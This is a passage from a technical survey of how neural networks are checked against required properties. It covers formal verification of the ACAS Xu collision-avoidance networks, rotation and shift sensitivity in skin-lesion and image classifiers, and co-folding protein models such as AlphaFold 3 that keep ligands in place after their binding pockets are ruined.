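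Property 2 failed far more often, but the violations were later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may give the all-clear the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The rule was therefore abandoned and the networks were kept. This is reasonable if repeating a turn does no harm, but someone has to examine what each violation would do in flight.

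General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Reluplex solved each of eight simple questions with known counterexamples in at most 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial solver that can handle on-off variables like those in the monotonicity proofs, solved three of them within four hours each, and two of the four logic solvers solved none.

The method is exact in theory, but the program used floating-point arithmetic for speed, so its proofs are not completely certain. The program measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 simplex steps and corrected it when it grew too large, which makes a wrong verdict unlikely.

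### Putting the networks in a moving aircraft

Each of the ten properties concerns a single run of one network. A network that satisfies property 3 always advises a turn when an intruder is close ahead, but the turn could be in the wrong direction, or the advice a second later could undo it. Checks of single runs are called open-loop. A closed-loop check also covers how the aircraft responds and how its movement changes the network's next inputs.

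Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the 45 networks prevent collisions in a closed loop. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, constant speeds and an intruder that flies in a straight line, all of which favour the system. They also rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each run of a network, which left a finite number of possible inputs. A computer could therefore run the networks on every input without analysing their weights.

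They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all near-collisions into small groups. A near-collision means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet (150 metres) apart horizontally, with no vertical separation. The first grid gave 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group and each possible last turn, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on all the grid points in that region, and keep those for which the advice really would have been that turn.
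4. Repeat this second by second. If no earlier states remain, the group is unreachable. If the trail leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres), where the system is not yet active, it describes a complete flight from a normal start to a near-collision.
5. Replay that flight with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft now miss each other, use a finer grid and try again.

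A near-collision that still occurs in the replay is a failure of the original networks within this model of flight, but a proof of safety covers only the version with rounded inputs.

The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. In one, an intruder approaches from behind on the left at 1,100 feet per second (1,200 km/h), while the unmanned aircraft flies at 114 feet per second (125 km/h). The unmanned aircraft has already crossed the intruder's path and is moving away from that path. The starting positions and speeds imply that they would pass about 4,260 feet apart if neither turned. After seven seconds, with the intruder 54,540 feet away, the network advises a weak right turn. It keeps advising right turns, weak at first and some strong in the last few seconds, until the aircraft has turned nearly 90 degrees and flown back into the intruder's path. A minute after the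 start, they are 254 feet apart.

The usual safety measure can miss such a case. It compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters, so a system that prevents many near-collisions scores well even if it causes a few.

Bak and Tran think a jump in one of the network's inputs, the intruder's direction, probably caused another near-collision. Directions just left and just right of straight behind are almost the same, but the network receives them as numbers close to π and −π, the two ends of the scale. When the intruder's direction crossed straight behind a few seconds before the end, the advice switched from weak left to strong right.

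In a third case, the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get away. That may reflect the system's limited range rather than an error in the network. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the original table, so these encounters alone don't show how many of the faults came from the compression.

They also compared the backward search with random simulation, drawing starting conditions evenly from the whole operating range. When both aircraft were at the same height, an average of 17 in every 1.5 million simulations ended in a near-collision. When the height difference changed, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million would have contained none. These rates don't estimate the risk in real traffic, where a near-supersonic intruder chasing a slow drone is presumably rarer than in an even sample. The backward search also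 found failures at aircraft speeds not seen in any of the random failures. For example, it found a near-collision with the unmanned aircraft flying at 964 feet per second, while the fastest in any failed random simulation with a changing height difference was flying at 343.

Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe for a faster unmanned aircraft, with its speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

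### The prototype is not the system in service

These failures were found in an early research prototype. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the ACAS Xu decision logic as a set of lookup tables. It treats neural networks as one proposed way to compress the tables and offers another that uses no network. The results therefore aren't evidence of a fault in a table-based ACAS Xu, and they don't concern TCAS, the older collision-avoidance system that large airliners must carry.

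The networks remain important because other researchers adopted them as a standard test for verifiers. Their known faults are useful in these tests, though the designers would want to fix the faults before any flight.

### How far verifiers have come

The original aircraft questions are now much faster to settle. Reluplex's 41 proofs of property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours each. In the 2026 contest, three tools settled all 186 aircraft questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. Graphics processors account for part of the improvement.

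The contest has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of questions. The next year's contest had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 questions about 553 networks. The second-place tool, vibecheck, was built largely by an AI coding agent that its developers directed over two months.

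The 2026 questions covered many kinds of rule:

| Application | Rule | Weights per network |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers for simple moving systems | The system stays safe or stable | 275 to 4,000 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | The predicted remaining life is stable under small input changes, moves in the right direction and stays in a stated range | 60,000 to 262,000 |
| Power grids | Predicted power flows nearly satisfy physical and operating limits | 4,000 to 680,000 |
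| Databases and video streaming | Errors stay bounded and outputs are monotonic | 33,000 to 37 million |
| Photographs of everyday objects | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | Up to 138 million |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The questions about the largest network range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 pixel values, and changing all the values leaves far more units whose state the bounds can't determine. One set of questions uses existing networks, including some of the aircraft ones, rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more of these units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

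The contest includes some modern architectures only in reduced form. One set of questions uses image classifiers built as vision transformers, which rely on the attention mechanism found in language models. Such networks are hard to verify, so the set uses small versions with two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. It tests whether changing each pixel by 1/255 of its range can change the label. For a camera on an indoor robot, the proofs cover movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

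Closed-loop proofs are even less advanced. *ARCH26*, the proceedings of a 2026 workshop on verifying physical systems, reports a separate contest for networks that control such systems, in which four tools worked on 12 problems. A proof for a real collision-avoidance system would also have to allow for sensor errors, late turns and intruders that manoeuvre, all of which Bak and Tran left out. Whether such a proof would satisfy aviation regulators is discussed near the end.

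For text, the contest's verifiers check only a small part of the system. One set of problems tests whether a classifier still recognises a reworded medical query, or a reworded question about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only the classifier, of about 4,000 weights, that takes this list as input. The proof covers a box-shaped region around the lists for the rewordings that the researchers generated, so another rewording with the same meaning could fall outside it.

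## Skin-lesion classifiers that change their answer when the photograph is turned

A photograph of a mole has no right way up, so turning it should not change whether a network detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, tested whether turning the photograph changed the answers of networks that tell melanomas from ordinary moles about as well as dermatologists do. Depending on the data set, the networks misclassified between 6.5% and 22% of the lesions in at least one position.

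### Networks on a par with dermatologists

Young and colleagues built four classifiers, each averaging the outputs of five convolutional networks. They took networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled everyday photographs, and trained them further on skin photographs. During this training they rotated the photographs and changed their brightness and contrast, a standard way to teach a network to ignore such changes. The results here are for Model A, which was trained on all the available skin photographs. The other three classifiers behaved similarly.

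Three of the seven test data sets contained only hand-picked, high-quality photographs, and the other four came from routine care. Dermatologists had also judged the lesions in three of the seven sets, and on those Model A did at least as well as the average dermatologist. One of the sets that dermatologists had judged held 101 lesions that doctors at a veterans' hospital had referred for remote consultation. Model A classified 77.2% of them correctly, although its results on validation data had suggested 90.7%.

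### Counting changed answers

Model A outputs a probability of melanoma. To turn this into a decision, Young and colleagues chose the threshold at which the model caught the same share of melanomas as the dermatologists did when deciding whom to biopsy. The threshold was 20.9% for the remote-consultation lesions. They then rotated and mirrored each photograph, changed its brightness and contrast, and ran the model on every copy. They counted the answer as inconsistent if the probabilities for one lesion fell on both sides of the threshold.

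They also compared different photographs of the same lesion from a single visit, which doctors routinely take from several angles and distances.

| Check on the remote-consultation lesions | Lesions with inconsistent answers |
|---|---|
| Altered copies of one photograph | 16 of 101 (15.8%) |
| Several photographs from one visit | 24 of 79 (30%) |

Sometimes the model was wrong about the original and right about the altered copy. The samples are also small. With 16 cases in 101, the true rate for similar lesions could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 24%.

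Most changes in probability were small, with a median of 0.014, so many of the inconsistent lesions were presumably already close to the threshold. Dermatologists may also waver over such lesions, but the study doesn't report how often they change their answers. The number of inconsistent lesions also depends on how many copies of each photograph are tested, because each copy is another chance to cross the threshold. Even so, a patient whose lesion is near the threshold could get a biopsy or reassurance depending on how the doctor held the camera.

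One melanoma from a set of dermoscopic photographs, taken through a lighted magnifier, shows what this means for a patient. The threshold for that set was 31.0%. As the researchers turned the photograph, the predicted probability dropped below the threshold, and the model classified the melanoma as a harmless mole. The following invented probabilities show how this can happen:

| | Upright | Quarter turn | Half turn | Three-quarter turn |
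|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Mirror image | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

A test on the upright photograph alone would record a correct answer, but two of the eight copies would send the patient home.

Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues (2021) found the same weakness in other networks. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*, they tested three common architectures on artificially altered photographs and on repeated photographs, and all three changed their answers in both tests. *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification* (2021) provides altered versions of 319 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses so that other developers can run such tests.

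### Why a shift of one pixel can matter

Small shifts are the easiest case to analyse. Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that moving an image by one pixel can change a convolutional network's answer, although the design of these networks was supposed to prevent this. They tested six ready-made networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When they moved the cropped area by one pixel, two published versions of the network ResNet50 changed their top answer for 6% and 14% of the photographs. When they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the figures were 20% and 29%. They did not search adversarially for the most damaging shift.

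A convolution slides a small filter across the image and records the filter's response at every position. If the image moves by one pixel, the responses move with it, and their total stays the same as long as nothing leaves the frame. A network that used only these totals would give the same output when the image shifts. But most networks reduce computation by subsampling at several layers, which means keeping only every second response.

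*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example with a row of eight pixels whose ends join up. The network takes the larger value from each pair of neighbouring pixels and keeps every second result.

| Step | Original row | Row shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Larger of each pair of neighbours | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
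| Keep every second value | 0 1 0 1 (total 2) | 1 1 1 1 (total 4) |
| Blur first, then keep every second value | 0.5 1 0.5 1 (total 3) | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 (total 3) |

The second row of the table contains the same values in both columns, but shifted. The total changes in the third row because subsampling keeps a different half of the values. After repeated subsampling, very few shifts leave the total unchanged. In one network Azulay and Weiss tested, the final layer keeps one position in 60 in each direction, so they expect exact invariance for only one shift in 3,600. They also trained classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers. Those that used early layers changed their answer for fewer than 5% of one-pixel shifts, and the rate rose with depth.

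### Blurring before subsampling

The last row of the table shows Zhang's repair, called anti-aliasing. It mixes each value with its neighbours before half of the values are dropped, so the dropped values still affect the result. With this change, ResNet50 gave the same answer after two different shifts for up to 2.1 percentage points more of the photographs. Its accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points, even though the mixing removes detail.

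In a later version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks and found that a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time for small pictures on a black background. They attribute this to the ReLUs. If a row containing a single 1 is blurred with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and every second value is kept, the result is 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on where the 1 was. Both results add up to 8, so the shift has not yet changed the total. If the next unit subtracts 5 from each value and applies a ReLU, the first row gives a total of 0 and the second a total of 1. (The paper prints 6 for the second, but the totals differ either way.) Whether the network is invariant therefore depends on the weights it has learned.

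Azulay and Weiss trained a network without any subsampling on small images. It was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as an ordinary network. They thought this approach would take too much computation for full-size photographs.

### What training on altered copies teaches

The training data for both the ImageNet and the melanoma networks included altered copies of images. Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches a network to ignore the changes only in images like those in its training data. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. Nearly all the ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the dog's face. A network can fit these pictures perfectly even if it is invariant only for faces of about that size and position.

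One-pixel changes altered about 10% of answers when the pictures were close to the usual size, and about 30% when they were less than half as wide. Among ordinary crops, the rate was near zero for photographs that closely resembled training images and approached 30% for the least typical ones.

Young and colleagues were surprised by how sensitive their networks were to rotation. They attribute this to training, which covers only some of the infinitely many angles at which a photograph can be turned. If skin-lesion classifiers, like other image classifiers, are more consistent on typical images, their answers are most likely to change on unusual photographs, which hand-picked test sets tend to leave out.

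### Averaging over copies, and symmetry built in

Another repair leaves the network alone and averages its predictions over several copies of the photograph, which is known as test-time augmentation. For a square photograph, there are eight copies that need no new pixel values, namely the four quarter turns and their mirror images. The averaged prediction is

f̂(x) = (1/8) Σ f(g·x),

where g runs over the eight changes. If the user turns the photograph by 90 degrees first, the program produces the same eight copies in a different order, so the average can't change. In the invented example it is 0.33 whichever copy the doctor happens to submit, which is above the threshold of 0.31.

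The proof makes no assumption about the network, but it covers only these eight changes. Turning the photograph by ten degrees produces eight different copies, so the average can change. A stable answer can also be wrong. If the half-turned photograph with a probability of 0.29 had shown a harmless mole, averaging would have turned a correct answer into a false alarm. A network that called every lesion a mole would pass any invariance test, and some protein models have a milder form of that fault.

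Averaging did not improve Model A's AUC, but it may still have made the answers more consistent, because AUC measures only ranking. Maron and colleagues, who did measure consistency, found that averaging, anti-aliasing and training on extra altered copies all reduced the number of changed answers without hurting performance, but none eliminated them. The gains were minor on repeated photographs of real lesions. Two real photographs differ in angle, lighting and focus all at once, so the eight copies made from one do not include the other.

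Symmetric architectures give the same guarantee as averaging but build it into the layers, a constraint by construction like DeepDB's additions and multiplications. In *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology*, Veeling, Linmans and colleagues (2018) used layers whose outputs rotate and reflect with the image to find tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes. Their network detected tumours significantly better and gave steadier predictions.

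*Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) presents a way to handle shifts with little computation. A simple formula scores every possible crop of the photograph, and the network receives only the highest-scoring crop. A slightly shifted photograph contains almost all the same crops, so the same one usually scores highest and the network receives identical pixels. The method fails only if the shift moves that crop out of the frame or brings in a higher-scoring one.

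| Repair | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training on altered copies | Nothing | Longer training |
| Blurring before subsampling | Nothing, once ReLUs follow | Retraining |
| No subsampling | Same answer for every whole-pixel shift that keeps the object in view | Much more computation |
| Choosing the crop by a formula | Same answer for a calculable share of photographs | One or two points of accuracy |
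| Averaging over eight copies | Same answer for quarter turns and mirror images | Eight runs per photograph |
| Symmetric architecture | The same as averaging | A new network, trained from scratch |

### Newer and larger networks

Many recent image models are vision transformers, trained on far larger collections than ImageNet. Shifman and Weiss tested whether scale had stopped image shifts from changing a model's label, using 1,000 photographs and the worst shift within a small range. The table shows how often the label changed.

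| Network | Accuracy | Worst one-pixel shift | Worst nine-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7% | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| DINOv2, a large vision transformer | 84.1% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| DINOv2 with the crop chosen by a formula | 82.4% | 1.2% | 10.6% |

The larger model halved the rate of violations. It also represents each photograph internally as a list of numbers, which other programs use as input, and this list was less stable than the model's labels. When Shifman and Weiss used it to find the most similar picture of the same kind of object, a one-pixel shift could change the result for 38% of the photographs.

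The most thorough recent measurements in medicine come from microscope images of tissue, which, like photographs of skin lesions, have no right way up. Pathologists' software increasingly relies on foundation models, which are large networks trained on millions of unlabelled tissue images, with a small classifier added for each task. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (Chen, Foit and colleagues, 2026) compares nine of these foundation models with six general-purpose image models.

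| | Nine tissue models | Six general models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for one copy that match the eight-copy average | 97.0% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy gained by averaging, in percentage points | 0.30 | 1.28 |
| Similarity of the internal descriptions of the eight copies (1 = same direction) | 0.953 | 0.942 |
| Images whose copies spread across a decision boundary, in the hardest data set | 9.9% | 33.9% |

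The 3% mismatch rate can't be compared with the 15.8% for Model A, because an image counts as a match in the 3% figure even if one of its other copies gets a different answer.

The third row shows, surprisingly, that turning an image changes the tissue models' internal description about as much as it changes that of the general models. The tissue models' answers are steadier because their descriptions of different tissues lie further apart, so the same amount of movement less often crosses from one class to another. Their answers could therefore change more often on a harder task, with classes closer together. Elphick, Turajlic and Yang (2024), in *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?*, had found that training on rotated copies makes the descriptions more invariant. According to Chen and colleagues, however, the similarity between an image's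 descriptions before and after turning barely predicts which answers will change, while the distance to the boundary between classes predicts it almost perfectly.

Similarity figures also vary between studies. *HistoFID* (2026) reports values from 0.72 to 0.98 for a quarter turn. Two of the lowest, 0.72 and 0.73, belong to models that also seem to be among the nine. With those two values, the average for the nine could be at most 0.94.

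Chen and colleagues advise against routine averaging for tissue models because it multiplies the computation by eight for a small gain. Averaging only the 21% of images with the least certain predictions kept about 85% of the gain on the hardest data set. But this loses the guarantee, because a prediction may be certain for an image in one position and uncertain for the same image in another. Averaging made no measurable difference for whole slides, where the diagnosis already combines hundreds or thousands of small images, unlike a diagnosis from a single photograph of a mole.

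The symmetric network gained nothing from averaging, as the theory predicts. *Equi-ViT* (2026) builds rotational symmetry into a transformer and reports steadier accuracy across angles, though it did not outperform convolutional networks overall.

Sensitivity to rotation may no longer be the most serious of these failures. When Chen and colleagues used slides without correcting for differences in staining, the tissue models' accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and averaging over copies recovered only about 0.3 points. Skin-lesion classifiers have a similar problem with the colour of the surrounding skin. *CAMEO* (2026) shows a lesion whose predicted probability changes widely when a program recolours only the skin around it. Training on recoloured photographs reduced the effect, but unrealistic backgrounds gave the network a new misleading cue. Invariance to skin tone is a less certain rule than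 invariance to rotation, because the risk of melanoma differs between people with light and dark skin.

The available test for language models that read images measures whether they can tell how far a photograph has been turned. *RotBench* (2025) presents photographs turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, has the model name the angle, and describes the task as challenging for the leading models of the time. Because the correct answer changes with the angle, the test doesn't measure whether a diagnosis stays the same. A model could fail it and still keep its diagnosis steady, or pass it and change the diagnosis, so a clinic that wants to use such a model on skin photographs would have to run the eight copies itself.

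## Protein structure models that ignore destructive changes

A diagnosis should stay the same when someone rotates the photograph, but a model can also fail by keeping its prediction the same when it should change. Proteins are useful for testing this because chemists know of many changes that should alter the prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once in the chain, that folds into a particular shape. Many proteins have a pocket that holds a small molecule, or ligand, and many medicines work by occupying such a pocket.

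AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, is a co-folding model, meaning that it predicts the atomic positions of a protein and a ligand together. Its inputs are the protein's sequence of residues and the ligand's chemical structure. The rule under test is that the ligand's predicted position must change if the residues that hold it are replaced so that it can no longer bind. A model that leaves the ligand where it was has a missing response, like the hospital models that barely reacted to falling blood oxygen.

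Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this rule on AlphaFold 3 and three similar models: RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They measured positions with the root-mean-square deviation,

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²)/N),

where dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of the ligand's atom i. The unit is the ångström (Å), a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and an RMSD below 2 Å usually counts as correct. On one standard test, AlphaFold 3 met this limit for about 81% of ligands without any information about where the pocket was. The previous best model managed 38%.

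### ATP in a ruined pocket

Their most detailed case is CDK2, an enzyme that helps control cell division, with ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Eleven of CDK2's roughly 300 residues have side chains within 3.5 Å of ATP. (The side chain is the part that differs from one amino acid to another.) Two of the eleven are positively charged lysines, which attract ATP's negatively charged phosphates. Masters and colleagues replaced all eleven residues in three ways and ran each model on the new sequences:

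- Removal: all eleven became glycine, which has almost no side chain.
- Packing: all eleven became phenylalanine, whose bulky, water-avoiding rings should fill the pocket.
- Inversion: each became an amino acid with very different properties. Six became tryptophan, the bulkiest amino acid, three became negatively charged aspartate, and the two lysines became glycine.

The inversion used the Miyata distance, √((Δp/σ_p)² + (Δv/σ_v)²), where Δp and Δv are the differences in polarity and volume between two amino acids, and σ_p and σ_v are the standard deviations of those differences. Replacing a lysine with glycine, for example, gives a distance of 3.54.

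To check that the changes prevent binding, the researchers ran physics simulations that calculate the forces between atoms as the ligand moves in and out of the pocket. The table's second column gives the resulting probability that ATP is within 2 Å of its original position.

| Change to the eleven residues | Probability in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All find the right place, with an RMSD from 0.2 Å (AlphaFold 3) to 2.2 Å (RoseTTAFold) |
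| Removal | 42% | All keep ATP in place |
| Packing | 0% | RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 keep ATP entirely inside the pocket; the others still favour the pocket |
| Inversion | 0% | All keep ATP in the pocket, in much the same position |

The removal test is much weaker evidence than the other two tests. ATP can still touch the protein's backbone, and the simulated probability fell only from 61% to 42%, so a model that leaves ATP in place is not clearly wrong. Several predictions in the other two tests also contained overlapping atoms, which no protein could have. The Boltz-1 and Chai-1 predictions showed small signs of adaptation after the inversion. Both placed part of ATP flat against one of the new tryptophans, which would be a favourable contact if ATP could get into the pocket.

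Because CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, Masters and colleagues repeated the tests on a complex that was not, another enzyme called MEK1 with an inhibitor in its ATP pocket. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 again predicted nearly the same position for the inhibitor after every change. RoseTTAFold failed even on the unaltered protein, so its results are weak evidence of whether it follows this rule.

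### Changing the ligand instead

Medicinal chemists often change a ligand one small group at a time, so a co-folding model's predictions must reflect such changes to be useful to them. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose in the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase. These groups get in the way and remove the hydrogen bonds that hold the sugar. In the simulations, the probability of finding glucose in its place fell from 91% to 81% with one methyl group, 6% with two and zero with three or more.

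AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold gradually moved the sugar out of the pocket but kept it nearby. Boltz-1 still placed it close to the original site after the last methyl group was added. Chai-1 moved it away after the first was added, and the researchers count this as the expected response. But judged by their own simulation, Chai-1 moved the sugar too early, and the three models that left it in place at this stage were more accurate.

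They also replaced ATP's phosphates, which give it a charge of −3, with groups that carry a charge of +1, +2 or +3. The pocket is positively charged and should repel these groups. At +1, none of the four models moved the ligand much. At +3, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the charged end partly out of the pocket, while RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 hardly moved the ligand.

The simulations did not reproduce the original position for any of the charged versions. However, the RMSD included the charged groups, so a ligand could count as unbound if its tail swung away while the rest stayed in place. The partial movement that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 predicted at +3 may therefore be roughly right.

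### How common the failure is

Masters and colleagues then tested only AlphaFold 3 with the three pocket changes on CASF-2016, a standard set of 285 complexes. With each change, more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had placed correctly stayed within 2 Å of their original position.

Discarding low-confidence predictions wouldn't remove the problem, because Masters and colleagues found that the share of ligands that stayed in place depended little on the model's confidence score. This score estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well the predicted distances around each atom will match the real structure, and users treat values above 70 as high. Among complexes with a score above 80, AlphaFold 3 placed 78% of ligands correctly in the unaltered proteins, and 42% to 52% were still in that position after the pocket had been ruined.

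Overlapping atoms are a separate fault that also occurs in ordinary predictions. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix on unaltered complexes. In 23.4% of the predictions, a ligand atom and a protein atom were closer than 0.75 times the sum of their radii. Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 that uses formulas from physics to steer the atoms as it places them, removed most of these overlaps but did not place the ligand correctly more often.

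### Changing up to 70% of a protein

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, changed far more residues than the pocket tests do, and examined the protein's overall shape rather than the effect on the ligand. They took 200 proteins, half single chains and half complexes of several chains, all published after AlphaFold 3's training data cutoff. They replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the residues with substitutes chosen to do damage, such as a large polar residue for a small oily one. Residues in the middle of the chain, which more often lie in the protein's core, were up to ten times as likely to be replaced. In a second experiment, they deleted 1% to 10% of the residues.

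They compared each result with the model's own prediction for the unaltered protein, using the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. Two structures that score above 0.5 usually have the same overall fold. With 40% of the residues replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same fold for single chains on average, and for over 40% of the complexes. Most single chains also kept their fold when a tenth of the residues were missing. At 70% replacement the predictions for single chains collapsed, so the results don't support the paper's discussion, which extends the claim to that level. The contacts between chains were more sensitive, and about half were wrong by 20% replacement.

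AlphaFold 3's confidence fell as more residues were replaced, but slowly. The score it uses to rank its predictions averaged 0.73 with 5% of residues replaced and 0.62 with 20%, and it dropped below 0.6, the usual threshold for high confidence, only at 40%. Deletions lowered the score faster, from 0.76 with 1% of residues missing to 0.48 with 10%.

Feldman and colleagues also report that when AlphaFold 3 produced five candidate structures for an unaltered protein, its score ranked the most accurate one first only about 25% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The wrong choice usually made little difference, since its TM-score was on average only 0.01 lower than that of the most accurate candidate.

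ESMFold, which is based on a protein language model, was much more sensitive. When 40% of one protein's residues were replaced, ESMFold's prediction had a TM-score of 0.29 against the original, compared with 0.75 for AlphaFold 3's. However, a large change isn't necessarily a correct one, and ESMFold is less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on natural proteins.

### Recall or relatives

One explanation is that the models recall structures from their training data. Škrinjar and colleagues tested this with 2,600 complexes published after the training data ended. The more a complex differed from anything in the training set, the less often the models placed the ligand correctly. A conventional physics-based program, given the true shape of the protein, did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, so the unfamiliar ones weren't physically harder. For the most familiar complexes, copying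 the ligand's position from the closest training example worked nearly as well as AlphaFold 3.

Boltz-2 was no better than Boltz-1 on unfamiliar complexes, even though its training data extend almost two years later. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* likewise reports that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 lose much of their accuracy on short protein fragments when the test excludes complexes that overlap with the training data.

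Recall of one particular complex can't fully explain this, though. MEK1 was not in the training data, and Masters and colleagues found no link between the number of training examples and how much a ruined pocket changed AlphaFold 3's predictions. The model may instead have learned where ligands sit in a family of similar pockets.

The other explanation is that the model relies on evolutionary information. Before predicting a structure, AlphaFold 3 searches databases for related proteins from other species and lines up their sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. Positions that tend to change together are often in contact, so the alignment contains much information about the protein's shape. If a user alters eleven residues of CDK2, the search will most likely find the same relatives, and the alignment will still describe a protein with an intact pocket.

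The preprint *AlphaInterp* (Feldman and Skolnick, 2026) tested this on 400 single-chain proteins by removing the alignment. The average TM-score against the laboratory structures fell from 0.94 to 0.54, and AlphaFold 3's internal representation of a protein was no longer stable, changing considerably when only 10% of the residues were replaced. Adding five to ten moderately distant relatives restored most of the accuracy, but sequences from unrelated proteins did not help. Results were almost the same for proteins with and without relatives in the training data. For the overall fold, the alignment is therefore the best-supported explanation.

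Reliance on the alignment explains the ligand positions less well. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* reports that AlphaFold 3 depends heavily on the alignment but Chai-1 and Boltz-1 do not. Yet those two also placed ATP in its binding pocket even after the pocket was ruined. An alignment also contains no information about ligands, which the models have to learn from known complexes. Most plausibly, the fold comes mainly from related sequences and the ligand's position mainly from similar training complexes, but nobody has tested this directly.

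### Were the models built for this?

A defender of the models could argue that they were made to predict natural proteins and shouldn't be expected to handle arbitrary damage. A University of Virginia training page on AlphaFold lists mutational analysis among the uses for which the model is not validated, and notes that the main contest used to validate it contained only evolved proteins. The training data consist almost entirely of stable proteins, so they include hardly any chains that fail to fold. A protein that unfolds also has no single shape for the model to predict, and a co-folding model has to output some position for the ligand.

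This is a good defence against part of the evidence. If 40% of a protein's residues are replaced with harmful ones, no one knows the right structure, and a model can at most be expected to report low confidence. The defence works poorly for overlapping atoms, which are impossible in any protein, natural or not. It also fails when people use the models for design. Some design programs repeatedly adjust a new protein's sequence according to how the output of a model like AlphaFold changes. Feldman and colleagues point out that if the output doesn't change, it can't guide these adjustments.

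The claims also differ in how much laboratory evidence supports them. Škrinjar and colleagues compared predictions with measured structures, so the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar complexes is well established. Only simulations support the claim that the pockets were ruined, and Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the effects of their mutations experimentally. They did alter the relevant regions of 15 proteins known to switch between two folds, and the predictions changed little. But these substitutions were also chosen to be harmful, so the correct structures of the altered proteins are unknown.

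Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026), in *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, compared crystal structures of 6,967 single mutants with those of their unaltered proteins. Two crystals of the same protein also differ slightly, so they divided the change around each mutation by this ordinary variation. For many mutants the ratio was close to 1, so the mutation had no measurable effect on the structure and a model is right to leave it unchanged.

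The correlation between AlphaFold 3's predicted changes and the measured ones was about 0.55 at the site of the mutation, but only about 0.2 among mutations that caused large changes. This drop probably isn't mainly due to looking at only part of the range, which often lowers a correlation. A simple physical measure, the change in how much of the surrounding residues is exposed to water, correlated at about 0.6 with the measured changes, and this did not fall for large ones. That measure can't replace AlphaFold 3, because calculating it requires the mutant's structure. The results were similar for 181 mutants that could not have been in the training data.

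These crystals probably understate the problem, since a mutant that no longer folds is unlikely to crystallize. However, *AI-predicted protein deformation encodes energy landscape perturbation* (2023) cites analyses suggesting that predicted structures can help estimate how a mutation affects stability. A correlation of 0.55 is consistent with that, so AlphaFold 3 responds to mutations to some degree, but least reliably to those that change the structure most.

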